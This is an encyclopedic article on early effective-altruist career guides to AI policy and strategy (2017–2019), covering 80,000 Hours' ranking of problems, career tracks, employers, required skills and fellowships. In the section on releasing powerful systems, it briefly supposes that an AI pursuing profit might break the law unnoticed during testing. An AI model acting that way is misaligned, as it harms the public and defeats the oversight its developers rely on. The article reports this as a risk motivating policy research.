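# Early effective altruist career guides to AI policy and strategy work, 2017–2019

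## Who was giving career advice on AI policy in 2017, and to whom

Between June 2017 and January 2019, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and its close collaborators published four guides for readers who wanted to work on AI policy and AI strategy. The earliest, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017), defines AI policy as the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI, by companies and other bodies as well as governments. AI strategy is the study of the field's largest questions, such as how humanity should handle the arrival of far more capable AI and how widely it should be shared. The guides came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

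### 80,000 Hours and how it chose problems

80,000 Hours, named after the approximate number of hours in a working career, began in 2011 when its founders could find no good advice about their own careers. It was still small when the first guides came out, with eight core staff at the end of 2017 and spending of about $770,000 that year. It was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

80,000 Hours started its advice with problems and then turned to jobs. It compared problems on three factors: scale (how much good solving the whole problem would do), neglectedness (how little money and effort already went into it) and solvability, which others in the movement call tractability. In *A framework for comparing global problems*, 80,000 Hours credited the foundation Open Philanthropy with the original framework and said that staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had helped develop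 it. Around February 2017, it defined solvability numerically, as the percentage of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources devoted to it.

With that definition, the good one more person would do is roughly the good that would come of solving the whole problem, times the share of it that doubling the effort would solve, times the proportion that person adds to the existing effort. 80,000 Hours scored each factor on a logarithmic scale, with two points standing for a factor of ten, so the scores could be added instead of multiplied. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, by Effective Altruism Concepts, summarised the results for 2016. Risks from AI came first, and 80,000 Hours judged them over a thousand times as promising a cause as health in the developing world, which came last.

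Robert Wiblin, then research director at 80,000 Hours, gave the figures behind the AI score in a 2017 problem profile. Scale scored 15 out of 16, based on an estimated 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century. Neglectedness scored 8 out of 12, based on annual funding of about $10 million and fewer than 100 people working on safety. Solvability scored 4 out of 8, because the team thought doubling effort would reduce the risk by around 1%.

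A rough calculation shows how a problem with such poor prospects of progress could still rank first. One recruit to a field of a hundred adds 1% to the effort. If doubling the effort removes 1% of the risk, that recruit removes about 0.01% of it, and the chance of catastrophe falls by between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand. That is a very large return on one career when the event could end civilisation. But the inputs were judgements. Wiblin offered no calculation for the 1% solvability figure, and if it is ten times too high or too low, so is the result.

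The evidence on timing was also thin. Wiblin relied on how quickly the Go program AlphaGo had overtaken the best human players, and on a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. Only 29 answered, and more than half of them gave a better than 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2050. Wiblin replied to doubters that the disagreement itself justified some insurance.

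### Career capital and personal fit

Readers persuaded by this still had to choose a job, and 80,000 Hours relied on two further ideas to advise them. Career capital is its name for the skills, contacts, credentials and other resources that improve a person's later options. Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a job compared with others who could take it.

80,000 Hours' career guide had stressed flexible career capital, which is useful in many lines of work, over the narrow kind, which is useful in only a few. In its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), the organisation counted the consequences among its mistakes. Readers who cared about its top problems had gone into consulting, software engineering or technology start-ups, when it would rather have seen most of them go to graduate school or directly enter one of its "priority paths", the careers it considers among the highest-impact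 options for those who suit them. It first drew up an explicit list of these paths in 2017. 80,000 Hours also admitted that readers tended to seize on its concrete suggestions and give personal fit too little weight. Both errors matter for AI policy, a field with so few openings in 2017 that much of the advice on it concerned what to do while waiting for one.

### Why policy looked neglected

By early 2017, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had spent two years encouraging people to go into technical safety research, the work of making AI systems do what their designers intend. It published a career review of that path in 2015, and by the end of 2016 it had identified 46 people with a relevant technical background who planned to take the path because of its advice (80,000 Hours, 2016). It had also found a machine learning researcher to mentor them. There was nothing similar for policy,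 but among other plans for 2017, 80,000 Hours hoped to write career reviews of the major policy options, compile a list of interested people and introduce them to mentors.

Brundage argued that AI policy and strategy mattered as much as technical safety and had become relatively more neglected, because the number of technical researchers had grown so fast. Spending figures from the time are consistent with that growing neglect. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, total spending on AI safety roughly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million, and in 2016 strategy budgets grew by only about 20% while industry put more money into technical work. Part of the growth in technical spending came from higher salaries, since several researchers had moved from universities and non-profits to better-paid posts at DeepMind and OpenAI, so the spending figures probably overstate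 the gap in work done.

Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, covers a mathematical model that his colleague Max Dalton had built to estimate the value of more money and people in AI safety. Technical research was easier to track in such a model than strategic work. Cotton-Barratt thought that new master's and doctoral courses in AI strategy and policy might supply the people the field lacked.

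Brundage also argued that the work most in need of people was a small part of AI policy. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later, and that a larger and faster-growing share dealt with nearer matters such as driverless cars and drones. He conceded that the line between short-term and long-term issues was not very solid. His estimate was an impression, not based on a count of people or papers, so it is weak evidence of the true proportion, though good evidence of how the field looked to someone working in it.

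### The institutions of 2017

A handful of organisations come up again and again in the guides:

- The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied both technical and strategic questions about AI (it closed in 2024).
- Open Philanthropy funded work on AI risk and in 2017 made its first grant to 80,000 Hours, which covered half of that year's fundraising.
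- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both at Cambridge University, housed academics working on AI safety and strategy.
- OpenAI, a laboratory that dated from 2015, had $1 billion in pledges and the declared aim of finding out how to make AI safe.
- DeepMind, which belonged to Google, was probably the largest group in the West trying to build general machine intelligence.

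The guides came from a small group of people who knew one another. Brundage was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Carrick Flynn, who wrote the second guide, had handled the institute's recruitment for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. Niel Bowerman, who wrote the fourth, had been its assistant director before 80,000 Hours hired him in 2017 to specialise in AI policy. Brundage thanked both Flynn and Bowerman for comments on his draft, and Flynn thanked Brundage. Agreement among the guides therefore counts for less than it would if strangers had written them. The writers were also sending readers towards institutions that employed them or their friends, though these connections gave them unusually good knowledge of who was hiring.

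### The readers

80,000 Hours wrote for what it called talented graduates in their twenties. In the autumn of 2016 it signed up 10,000 students at 12 target universities to its newsletter, which had 88,000 subscribers by the end of the year. In notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours put the age range at 20 to 40. Its example of a promising applicant for advice was someone with a quantitative degree from a top-20 university who had become interested in AI safety through its articles.

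In September 2017 the site had about 163,000 visitors, of whom 225 applied for one-to-one coaching and 41 received it. Most of those it coached already had some tie to effective altruism. Flynn was more explicit about the audience, addressing people "already interested" in the field because of its possible effect on the far future, and none of the authors was trying to persuade sceptical civil servants.

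Ben Garfinkel was one of the people 80,000 Hours advised in person. He was about to graduate from Yale and was considering further study in quantum cryptography when he met a member of its staff at one of its events. Over dinner they discussed the field's likely social effects, which the adviser thought could be good or bad. 80,000 Hours then made introductions for him and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. By December 2016 he was a researcher in a Yale group on the global politics of AI.

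80,000 Hours recorded only 50 major changes of career plan in 2017, and it described five in AI policy or strategy. Two of those five people already worked in government and planned to focus more on AI safety. The other three were at leading universities and had switched their focus to the field, two of them through doctorates in law and political science. The organisation's 2017 review also listed the risk that online articles would draw unqualified people into fields where it is easy to do harm, and gave AI policy as its example.

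### The four documents and their later edits

The dates of the four guides are known to within a day or so. An online bibliography dates Brundage's guide to 7 June 2017, but Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, announced it on a podcast page dated 6 June. Flynn (2017), *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, followed in September. 80,000 Hours' *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* came out in August 2018, and Bowerman's guide to US policy careers, 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, came out in January 2019.

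| Short name | Author | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 guide | Miles Brundage, for 80,000 Hours | 7 June 2017 | Roughly 9,000 words in its present form |
| Flynn's post | Carrick Flynn, on the Effective Altruism Forum | 27 September 2017 | 3,600 words by its author's count |
| The 2018 list | 80,000 Hours | 12 August 2018 | Five broad career categories and ten priority paths |
| The 2019 US guide | Niel Bowerman, for 80,000 Hours | 31 January 2019 | Roughly 12,500 words in its 2023 revision |

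Editors have altered the 2017 guide several times while leaving Brundage's name and his Oxford post at the top, so its current text can't be assumed to be the original. Its reading list includes an overview of the field from 2022. Its list of employers opens with the Centre for the Governance of AI, but around the turn of 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute was still introducing readers to its Governance of AI Program. A note to US citizens changed again between July 2025 and July 2026. The guide now recommends only certain jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, such as those in safety and policy. In the 2017 profile, Wiblin called both good places to work without that restriction, so it is probably a later addition too.

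That profile is also the best check on which parts of the guide date from 2017, because the two share several passages. The shared passages, all from 2017, include the warning that careless advocacy could worsen an arms race or discredit the field, the remark that practitioners need stronger social skills than researchers, and the advice to build career capital because nobody yet knew which government body would matter most. The under-10% estimate is not in the profile, so the guide's current text is the only evidence for it, though nothing about it suggests that it was added later.

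The US guide changed more. 80,000 Hours rewrote it in July 2023 and now publishes it as *Working in US AI policy*. The 2019 forum announcement has the original summary, which made stronger claims. It said there was room for "hundreds of people", which the revision qualifies with "potentially", and it mentioned a chance of having little impact, which the revision calls "significant". Giving Compass, a service for donors, published an extract from the older text that names only DeepMind and OpenAI as the leading laboratories. In the same extract, Bowerman reported little sign of governments engaging with speculative long-term risks. The revision adds Anthropic and drops that remark. Any budget figure on the current page, such as the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2024, is also newer than the original guide.

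The 2018 list has changed its title. Within seven weeks of publication, 80,000 Hours announced it on the forum as *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018). That announcement keeps the paths in their original order. Flynn's post still has its 2017 wording, including a job deadline of 29 September, but is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

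## June 2017: Brundage's guide and its division between researchers and practitioners

Miles Brundage had recently started at Oxford when he wrote the 2017 guide. The *FHI Annual Review 2016* lists him as the Future of Humanity Institute's new policy research fellow, and he was still finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University on the social side of science and technology. Before that he had worked on energy policy in Washington, and he told Wiblin that he had moved to AI because it seemed more neglected and could have very large effects. He therefore had some experience of both research and practice, the two kinds of work into which his guide divided the field.

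### What counted as AI policy

Brundage defined AI policy as "societal" rather than "governmental" because many kinds of decision-makers are involved. By this definition, a laboratory makes AI policy when it decides whether to publish its source code, as does an engineers' association when it drafts ethical standards. This gave job seekers many more places to look, since a job at DeepMind could be policy work just as much as one on the staff of a congressional committee.

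The questions Brundage called AI strategy included which research problems should come first and how widely to share advanced AI. An appendix on openness partly addresses the second question. If laboratories publish their work, science may move faster and authoritarian control or domination by a single power becomes less likely, but malicious people can misuse the results and developers may end up racing one another. Brundage mostly treated such questions as part of long-term AI policy, so he described no separate career for strategists. Three months later, Flynn treated strategy research as a separate stage that had to come before much concrete policy research and implementation.

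### Short-term and long-term issues

Brundage used "short-term AI policy" for issues society was already dealing with in 2017: liability for driverless cars, fairly small-scale job losses, algorithmic bias and increasingly automated surveillance. Long-term AI policy covered issues that would arise only with much more advanced AI, or would become much more serious with it, particularly if progress was rapid. His examples were AI safety risks and geopolitical instability over human-level or superintelligent systems. He sorted issues by how capable AI would have to be for them to matter. The names referred to time because of the common view then that human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term.

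The line was "not very solid" partly because experts disagreed widely about how long advanced AI would take, so the long-term issues could arrive early. Employment also belongs on both sides of the line, since some workers were already losing their jobs and the most severe economic effects might come later than the safety problems.

Security is another subject that involves both current and later risks, and Brundage told Wiblin that he tried to choose such subjects for his own research. People already used AI to detect cyberattacks in 2017, and the US military research agency DARPA had recently run a contest in automated hacking and defence. Brundage did not know whether later risks would be larger versions of these or different in kind. Much of the career advice depends on the answer. Someone who spends five years on today's cybersecurity rules is learning the subject that will matter most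 if later risks are larger versions of current ones, but is mainly gaining contacts and a reputation if they are different in kind.

Brundage gave reasons for working on both near-term and long-term issues. Near-term work provides experience, and some of the same policy tools might apply to more powerful systems. Because the problem already exists, people can also be more confident that they are helping. But he doubted that most decisions about narrow systems would have very long-lasting effects in themselves. He thought long-term issues had much larger stakes, and since few people had developed the ideas, he expected a contribution there to do significantly more good. He still called short-term research a necessary or useful step for many people, who would first need to build skills and credibility.

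*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report on Brundage's reading list, claimed that the right policy for the present is the same whatever one's time horizon. Brundage thought the report arguably the best written of several by governments, and he told readers to examine that claim critically, though he didn't offer a rebuttal. If the claim is true, the distinction between near-term and long-term problems is of little help to a government deciding what to do this year. It could still help a person decide what to study, because someone has to prepare for the later problems even if the first steps are the same.

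### Four roles, and why research came before advocacy

Brundage advised readers to ask where they would have the largest effect on the most important issues, and described four roles. People in direct research analyse strategic questions, evaluate proposed solutions and suggest new ones. People in government gather the views of interested groups, negotiate with colleagues over what is feasible and carry out solutions, and people in industry can do some of the same work inside a company. Advocates draw attention to particular problems and to people with good solutions. Recruiters explain the options to newcomers, connect job seekers with employers and persuade people that the field matters.

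Brundage put research ahead of advocacy for the time being because there were few good proposals to promote. He expected the balance to shift, and thought advocacy might eventually be critical if the preferred solution needed support from many different parties. Until then, he recommended that people with research experience strongly consider working directly on the open questions.

Brundage told Wiblin in more detail how little there was to promote. The Asilomar AI principles had come out of a conference in California earlier that year, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Flynn had written a paper on what policy for machine superintelligence should aim at. Brundage thought these were useful statements of what people wanted to avoid, such as an arms race, but that it was not clear what any individual could do to stop one, and that the field had nothing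 "super actionable" yet.

Brundage compared the state of AI policy with that of technical AI safety a few years before. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and other writings had given people a vocabulary for the problem, researchers had then drawn up concrete agendas, and by 2017 there were a fair number of job advertisements. He thought AI policy could make the same transition over the next few years. The comparison is a good argument for research, but it also weakens the case for leaving advocacy until later. He credited Bostrom's book, and the talks and newspaper articles of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with winning attention and legitimacy for AI safety before the research agendas existed. Under his own description of the four roles, raising awareness of a problem is advocacy and does not require a finished proposal.

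Brundage told Wiblin that he was slightly biased towards direct work, and that listeners should take his view with a grain of salt because he wanted more people to help with the problems he was working on.

By October 2024, the supply of proposals had improved enough to change Brundage's own plans. He announced in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he would combine research with advocacy, because in some cases only awareness or political will was missing. His examples were funding for the US AI Safety Institute and for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of advanced chips. He still found many other ideas bad or too vague to judge, especially those about international competition. This is consistent with his 2017 argument, which put research first only while good proposals were scarce.

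### The two tracks and their employers

Brundage described four roles but wrote at length about only two, the AI policy researcher and the AI policy practitioner. For advocacy and recruitment, he referred readers to 80,000 Hours' profile on promoting effective altruism. The researcher becomes an expert on the problems and possible interventions and tries to add to what people know about them. The practitioner puts policy ideas into effect. Brundage split each track into short-term and long-term work and named employers for all four combinations.

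The long-term research list has grown since. Its first entry is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute, so this entry has probably replaced one for the institute itself. The list now also includes an AI programme that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, announced on 25 July 2017, seven weeks after the guide came out (CNAS 2017). The entry for Harvard's Belfer Center refers to a July 2017 report on AI and national security, so it was probably added later too.

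| | Short-term issues | Long-term issues |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Universities with enough people on related questions, such as Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley, MIT, Washington and Stanford; Brookings, CNAS, RAND, Data & Society, Amnesty International and the Alan Turing Institute; consultancies such as McKinsey; Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Baidu, Tencent and Amazon; the Federal Aviation Administration, for drones; the engineers' association IEEE, the AI researchers' association AAAI and the Partnership on AI | The two Cambridge centres (Existential Risk and the Future of Intelligence); DeepMind; Google Brain; OpenAI; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; possibly the US research agencies IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Later additions: GovAI, the CNAS programme and probably the Belfer Center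 |
| Practice | The US National Security Council and the Pentagon's policy office, for autonomous weapons; the UN disarmament bodies UNIDIR and UNODA; the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots; the US Department of Labor and Domestic Policy Council; national legislatures; state and local governments; Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI | Cabinets; the US National Security Council; the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; the US Congress, for example as an analyst on the House science committee; the United Nations; the European Commission; "key companies" |

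Without its later additions, the guide lists about half a dozen places to do long-term research, plus some government bodies Brundage was unsure about. He called the list nearly comprehensive. So the research he thought most valuable had few employers, and he advised people to ask about positions that were unadvertised or not yet open.

Google, DeepMind and OpenAI are in three of the table's four cells, and they are presumably among the "key companies" in the last one. The White House science office is a possible employer for both long-term researchers and long-term practitioners. A reader therefore can't tell much from an employer's name about which track a job belongs to. The government posts are mostly American, though Brundage mentioned equivalents in other countries. Baidu and Tencent are the only Chinese employers listed, and only under short-term research, even though he remarked that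 China's profile in AI was rising quickly.

### What separated a researcher from a practitioner

Workplace only loosely distinguishes researchers from practitioners. Brundage said that people could do policy research in government, industry, universities or nonprofits. He said governments did not usually produce fundamentally new ideas, at least on long-term policy, though he thought that might change as they came to appreciate what AI meant for security and the economy. Neither of the practice cells includes universities.

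He gave firmer advice on choosing among research jobs. People with more than one option should prefer a job that kept them close to technical experts, so that their scenarios for AI's development stayed plausible, and gave them some freedom to set their own aims and influence the organisation. Because experts disagreed so much, he also told researchers to follow AI trends themselves and to study the range of plausible scenarios more than any single forecast.

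Brundage told Wiblin that policy staff at a laboratory do much the same work as academics, identifying problems and how to solve them, but can see which problems the newest systems are actually causing. Staff in Congress or Parliament, he said, learn what is politically practical and may be able to act on what researchers have found. He hoped that people who cared about the long-term questions would be there when legislators took up those questions.

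Practitioners needed stronger social skills than researchers because, as Brundage described it, much government work consists of consulting people and reaching agreement with colleagues. He asked Nick Beckstead, who researched and funded AI work at Open Philanthropy, how important it is to be good at office politics. Beckstead answered that it was likely to be very important for practitioners and less essential for researchers. This was one funder's brief opinion, but it fits the rest of the guide. Beckstead also thought that a self-directed person could plausibly make progress on strategy questions alone, as a way of testing their ability. Practitioners, however, have to work within an organisation.

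The tracks also differed in timing. Brundage thought it would probably be years before long-term practice, as opposed to research, became especially critical. Which organisations mattered would depend on the policies proposed by then, and readers would know more about that later. He suggested it might make sense for people without clear credentials in long-term issues to spend the next few years gaining knowledge and experience, and said they did not have to aim for the best possible organisation straight away.

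Brundage pointed out that the same person can contribute some ideas and implement others, and he later did both at OpenAI. According to his 2024 account of leaving, he spent more than six years there, first as a research scientist on the policy team, then as head of policy research and finally as an adviser on the company's readiness for highly capable AI. His teams published research on regulating advanced AI and influenced how OpenAI released its products, for instance by starting its external testing programme. He left partly because OpenAI constrained what he could publish, and partly because he wanted to be less biased and thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry.

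In his later career advice, *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, Brundage (2024) divided the field a little differently, into research, implementation and engagement with outside groups, and said that many jobs mix them. A trust and safety team at an AI company, for example, might do a lot of implementation along with some research and engagement. He also compared employers, grouping industry with government because both offer a close view of decisions and new technology but less freedom to publish. He grouped universities with civil society, which offer more independence but less inside information. This comparison may be more useful than the two tracks of 2017 to someone choosing a first job, because it covers working conditions at different employers, whatever the job title.

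### How practitioners were supposed to position themselves

Brundage could not name the best place for a practitioner to end up, because nobody knew which body would make the important decisions. He recommended getting into the most influential and relevant position possible, since the higher people rose in a government or a major AI company, the more likely they were to be able to determine policy as AI matured. He advised moving gradually towards more senior and relevant posts in the executive or legislative branch, and being ready to change agencies if the political climate favoured a different one. He saw jobs in state and local government, or at small companies, mainly as a way to gain experience, except in places like California, whose rules might set an example for others, and at especially promising start-ups.

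The situation in Washington in June 2017 explains why Brundage was so unspecific. Donald Trump had been president for less than five months, and no one really knew what his administration's agenda on AI would be. Brundage told Wiblin that he would normally have recommended the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but no one had yet been nominated to direct it.

Wiblin raised the worry that someone might succeed in politics but end up on a congressional committee with no say over AI. Brundage replied that people in politics have to be opportunistic and should consider leaving a committee that is losing its relevance. One job would not lock them in, and their contacts and experience would still be useful elsewhere. He also disagreed that a person had to be where the technology was being developed. The White House had brought together experts in law, economics, AI and safety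 at four workshops in 2016, and its report on them had helped frame the discussion.

He was less sure about the armed forces and the intelligence services. He thought a senior job in policy or strategy would offer a better chance of affecting how the military used AI than one in operations or logistics, and would provide connections and an understanding of the problem even without that chance. He would not recommend it to everyone. Arms control work at the State Department could be very useful because the AI safety and policy community was weak on the subject, but he added that the department was a very large bureaucracy.

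Rising through the ranks conflicts somewhat with being opportunistic. Agencies often promote people who stay, and someone who changes agencies whenever the politics change may have to start again at a lower level. Brundage did not discuss this directly, though he thought people could advance very quickly in AI policy because so few worked in it. He told readers to apply for key roles as soon as they came up, provided they had a back-up plan, and to be ready to enter or leave government during big shifts in power.

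A more serious difficulty is that the advice for future practitioners to work their way up depends on there being years to spare, and the guide doesn't estimate how many there will be. Brundage opened the guide by calling the field's questions urgent because solutions could take a long time to implement, some questions would be easier to deal with before opinions and interests had hardened, and nobody could rule out sudden advances in AI. If AI improves gradually, it makes sense for researchers to find answers first while future practitioners advance in their careers. After a sudden advance, many of those practitioners would still be in junior posts when the decisions were made.

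### One question, two jobs: when is it safe to release a powerful system?

The guide's research question about deploying broad-scope systems illustrates the two tracks well. Beckstead listed it first when Brundage asked him which questions he most wanted answered. A broad-scope system, as Brundage used the term, can reason creatively over long periods, and its behavior may be very hard to predict. If its makers specify its goal badly, the result could be a global catastrophe. Even a system that shares its user's aims could cause trouble. A system with the goal of making money might break the law to do it, and its developers might see no sign of this during testing.

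Developers may also release such a system too early because they fear losing to a competitor. Brundage told Wiblin about *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute that modelled this temptation to skimp on safety. The model examined only certain assumptions, and Brundage thought there were reasons to be more optimistic than its results suggested. But he agreed that good safety research would not be enough if nobody had a reason to apply it.

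He sketched a possible solution in which AI developers would agree that anyone who wanted access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power had to submit to safety monitoring and follow certain best practices. The attraction is that no developer would have to act against its own interests. Brundage said the idea was not fully worked out, and working it out would be the researcher's job.

The researcher might start with the incentives. A developer has a reason to join only if access is worth more to it than the delays and lost performance that monitoring causes. This is a weakness in the idea, because the leading developer already has the best methods and plenty of computing power, so it gains the least from access. It is also the developer most likely to build a dangerous system first. One remedy is to make monitoring less burdensome, and Brundage made a similar point when he said that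 efficient safety measures would make coordination easier. Another remedy is for whoever controls the supply of computing power to refuse it to developers that stay out. Brundage noted that a fairly small number of organisations held most of the computing power and talent, so an agreement might need only a few members.

The researcher would then have to define the terms. Brundage asked whether the parties should agree in advance on what counts as a risky deployment and when one is legitimate, and which sorts of agreement anyone could enforce. These questions are partly legal, and the history of nuclear and chemical weapons agreements is relevant to them. They are also partly technical, since an inspector needs something to measure. The result would be a paper or draft agreement that others could use.

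Brundage did not describe the practitioner's part in this question, but his account of the role suggests what it would be. A practitioner at a laboratory would find out how long the monitoring would delay a release and which trade secrets it might expose, then try to persuade the executives to sign. If they did, the same person might write the rules that staff had to follow before a launch. A practitioner in government would have to establish which agency had the authority to take part, win over other departments and perhaps negotiate with foreign governments that suspected a trick. Either might find the draft unworkable, for example because the inspectors would need access that no company would grant, and send it back to the researcher.

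In June 2017 there was no draft to sign, so practitioners could do little about this question directly. Brundage did tell Wiblin that governments could hire some AI experts of their own to deal with a crisis, without waiting for the research. He was much more cautious about governments leading on the longer-term issues, because that might make AI look even more like a national security contest and add to the arms race that people in the field were trying to prevent.

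## June 2017: the skills and credentials the guide asked for

Brundage advised readers to become familiar with many disciplines and to develop deep expertise in at least one. A safety agreement between AI developers, like the one he sketched, raises questions in computer science, law, economics and international relations, and few people have studied all four. He called AI policy "not a very mature domain". No single textbook covered the essentials, and he thought crucial insights might lie in subjects he had not listed.

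### Many disciplines, one of them in depth

He listed AI first. People who know the technology can separate hype from reality and think sensibly about how the field might develop.

Political science and public policy help explain what institutions can do and what limits them. Scholars in these fields had already studied nuclear arms races and cyber-conflict between states, which resemble some of the problems advanced AI might cause. Degrees in these fields also tend to teach statistics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Brundage thought the sub-field of science and technology policy was especially relevant because it provides many past cases to learn from.

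Many people already working on AI policy had trained in law. Brundage thought law was useful for the detailed issues that organisations would face, while political science was more abstract. For example, a political scientist might study whether governments would accept inspections of their AI laboratories, while a lawyer might study who is liable if an inspector leaks a trade secret. Legal training also helps people find ways to influence how companies develop AI, and international law provides norms that may constrain governments.

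Brundage considered economics essential for anyone studying the future of work. He also recommended industrial organisation, which deals with how firms compete, and game theory, for working out how to get the developers of very advanced AI to cooperate.

Brundage described the other social sciences more briefly. Science and technology studies, a field close to his own doctoral subject, examines how scientists and engineers make decisions. Sociology and anthropology are relevant to AI's social and economic effects, psychology to how people deal with AI and robots, and media studies to public attitudes and to AI systems that can persuade. Philosophers can frame policy questions rigorously, and ethics is needed to judge which futures are preferable. His examples of philosophers were Bostrom and Toby Ord, both then at Oxford.

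The last subject was security, which included security studies, intelligence studies and national security experience. Brundage expected armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI much more, and he said that experts on these subjects were underrepresented in the field. Apart from AI itself, security is the only subject on the list for which he mentioned a shortage, so this is the guide's best hint about which to choose for readers who could do equally well in several. He did not otherwise rank the disciplines, and 80,000 Hours ranked degrees more firmly only later.

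Such a long list suits a new field, where almost anyone with a good degree has something to contribute, but it is less useful to a student choosing a course. Brundage was no more specific when he talked to Wiblin. He said people interested in AI at the Future of Humanity Institute were taking or about to start degrees in machine learning, cybersecurity and even zoology, as well as his own subject. He thought it was important to find a supervisor who would support interesting work. In an appendix to the guide, Beckstead could suggest only one good supervisor for a doctorate in AI policy, Allan Dafoe. Otherwise, he suggested doing a doctorate at Oxford and looking for ways to work with the institute there.

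Wiblin also asked whether people should do a doctorate at all or go straight to a company like Google if they could. Brundage replied that a doctorate opens up more jobs, partly because universities often have rules about which degrees a post or pay grade requires. But he said it also takes years, and someone with a clear opportunity to do useful work might make better use of that time. He suggested part-time study as a compromise.

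### Learning to talk to AI researchers

Brundage expected people in every discipline to keep up with AI. His rule of thumb was to read about three AI papers a week, to know what was happening in the field, learn its terms and be able to tell real AI news from fake. Beginners could first take an online course, such as Andrew Ng's, and subscribe to Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*.

Brundage set "interactional expertise" as the minimum standard for technical vocabulary, meaning the ability to understand and discuss a specialist field much as its members do, without being able to do the work. Brundage explained it as being able to pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference, even if one could not write a new research paper.

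The term comes from the sociology of science. From the mid-1990s Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. By the end of the decade he could hold technical conversations with them, although he had never built apparatus or done calculations in the field. He called this ability interactional expertise. The physicists also had contributory expertise, meaning they could advance the subject themselves. According to *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015), the term "interactional expertise" first appeared in print in 2002, and Collins first discussed it fully in 2004.

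Collins set a demanding standard. In 2000, he argued with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, the American project to build gravitational wave detectors four kilometres long. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique that increases the light inside the instrument. It had not, and the full-size detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether power recycling might produce noise that the prototype had never revealed. Barish agreed that it might, but he thought hard work could overcome it.

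Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, describes a formal test he later took. A physicist emailed the same seven non-mathematical technical questions to Collins and to another physicist. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and the other two thought he was the physicist. The organisers made the test easier for him by removing obvious signs of personal style, but Collins had also had nearly ten years of close contact with the field.

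Casual conversation at a conference is a much lower bar. Collins and Evans had warned against an "interactional expertise lite", in which people use the term to justify taking part in technical debates without showing that they have the expertise. Brundage used the term for a goal, so the warning only partly applies to him. But readers who got through a chat with a machine learning researcher could easily overestimate their own judgement. Collins and Evans suggested the better exercise of asking what kinds of technical question one could not answer.

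Their research also casts doubt on how much someone can learn from reading three papers a week. Collins calls what outsiders learn from journals alone "primary source knowledge". Specialists ignore some published papers, and an outsider can't tell which ones. Elsewhere, Brundage told readers to talk to AI researchers and go to their conferences. If Collins is right, these conversations are necessary for learning the field and matter at least as much as the reading.

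Collins also gives people in policy a good reason to want this kind of expertise. Managers of large scientific projects, reviewers of papers and members of funding committees all have to judge work they don't do themselves. At the high-level meetings he attended at the US National Science Foundation, people made technical decisions by talking, without doing calculations or experiments. A government official who has to decide whether to believe a company's safety tests is in much the same position.

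Brundage was more relaxed about the technical standard in the interview, telling Wiblin he wasn't sure people needed any specific level of technical understanding to make some contribution. Someone could study how authoritarian states might use AI, for example, by reading what scholars had written about surveillance and coercion. He saw plenty of room both for people who were good at summarising research and for people with very strong technical backgrounds who could work on the game theory of arms races. The two statements are compatible if he expected three papers a week only of people making a career in the field.

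Wiblin asked whether people who knew too little might bring the area into disrepute. Brundage thought this was a reasonable concern, but said there were also risks if people who had something to contribute failed to help. He advised newcomers to compare their beliefs with surveys of experts, build confidence gradually and remain modest about subjects they did not know well.

He later changed the emphasis from reading to practice. Brundage (2024) wrote in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy* that the most important technical skill is an intuitive understanding of the newest systems, gained by experimenting with many of them. He still listed fluency in the field's jargon, along with some mathematics and basic coding.

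### Degrees, internships and fellowships

For undergraduates, Brundage suggested a double major in computer science and one of political science, public policy or economics. He said the choice depended on the student's strengths and on how good the courses were at their university.

His main advice to everyone else was to start working on the problems straight away, while meeting people and gaining experience. He especially recommended working in or around governments and companies, and suggested internships in the White House, Congress, a federal agency, a state or local government, an advocacy group or a company's policy or legal department. His reason was that much of what policy people know is not in books. They learn on the job who the key people are, which issues are politically possible and which "levers to pull". Collins made a similar argument about physics, where newcomers learn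 much of what they need from the people around them.

Brundage named four American fellowships:

- The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places people with recent doctorates in Congress and the executive branch.
- The Presidential Management Fellowship recruited people with new graduate degrees into federal agencies, until Donald Trump ordered its end in 2025.
- Presidential Innovation Fellows bring experience from the technology industry into government.
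- White House Fellows spend a year working for senior officials.

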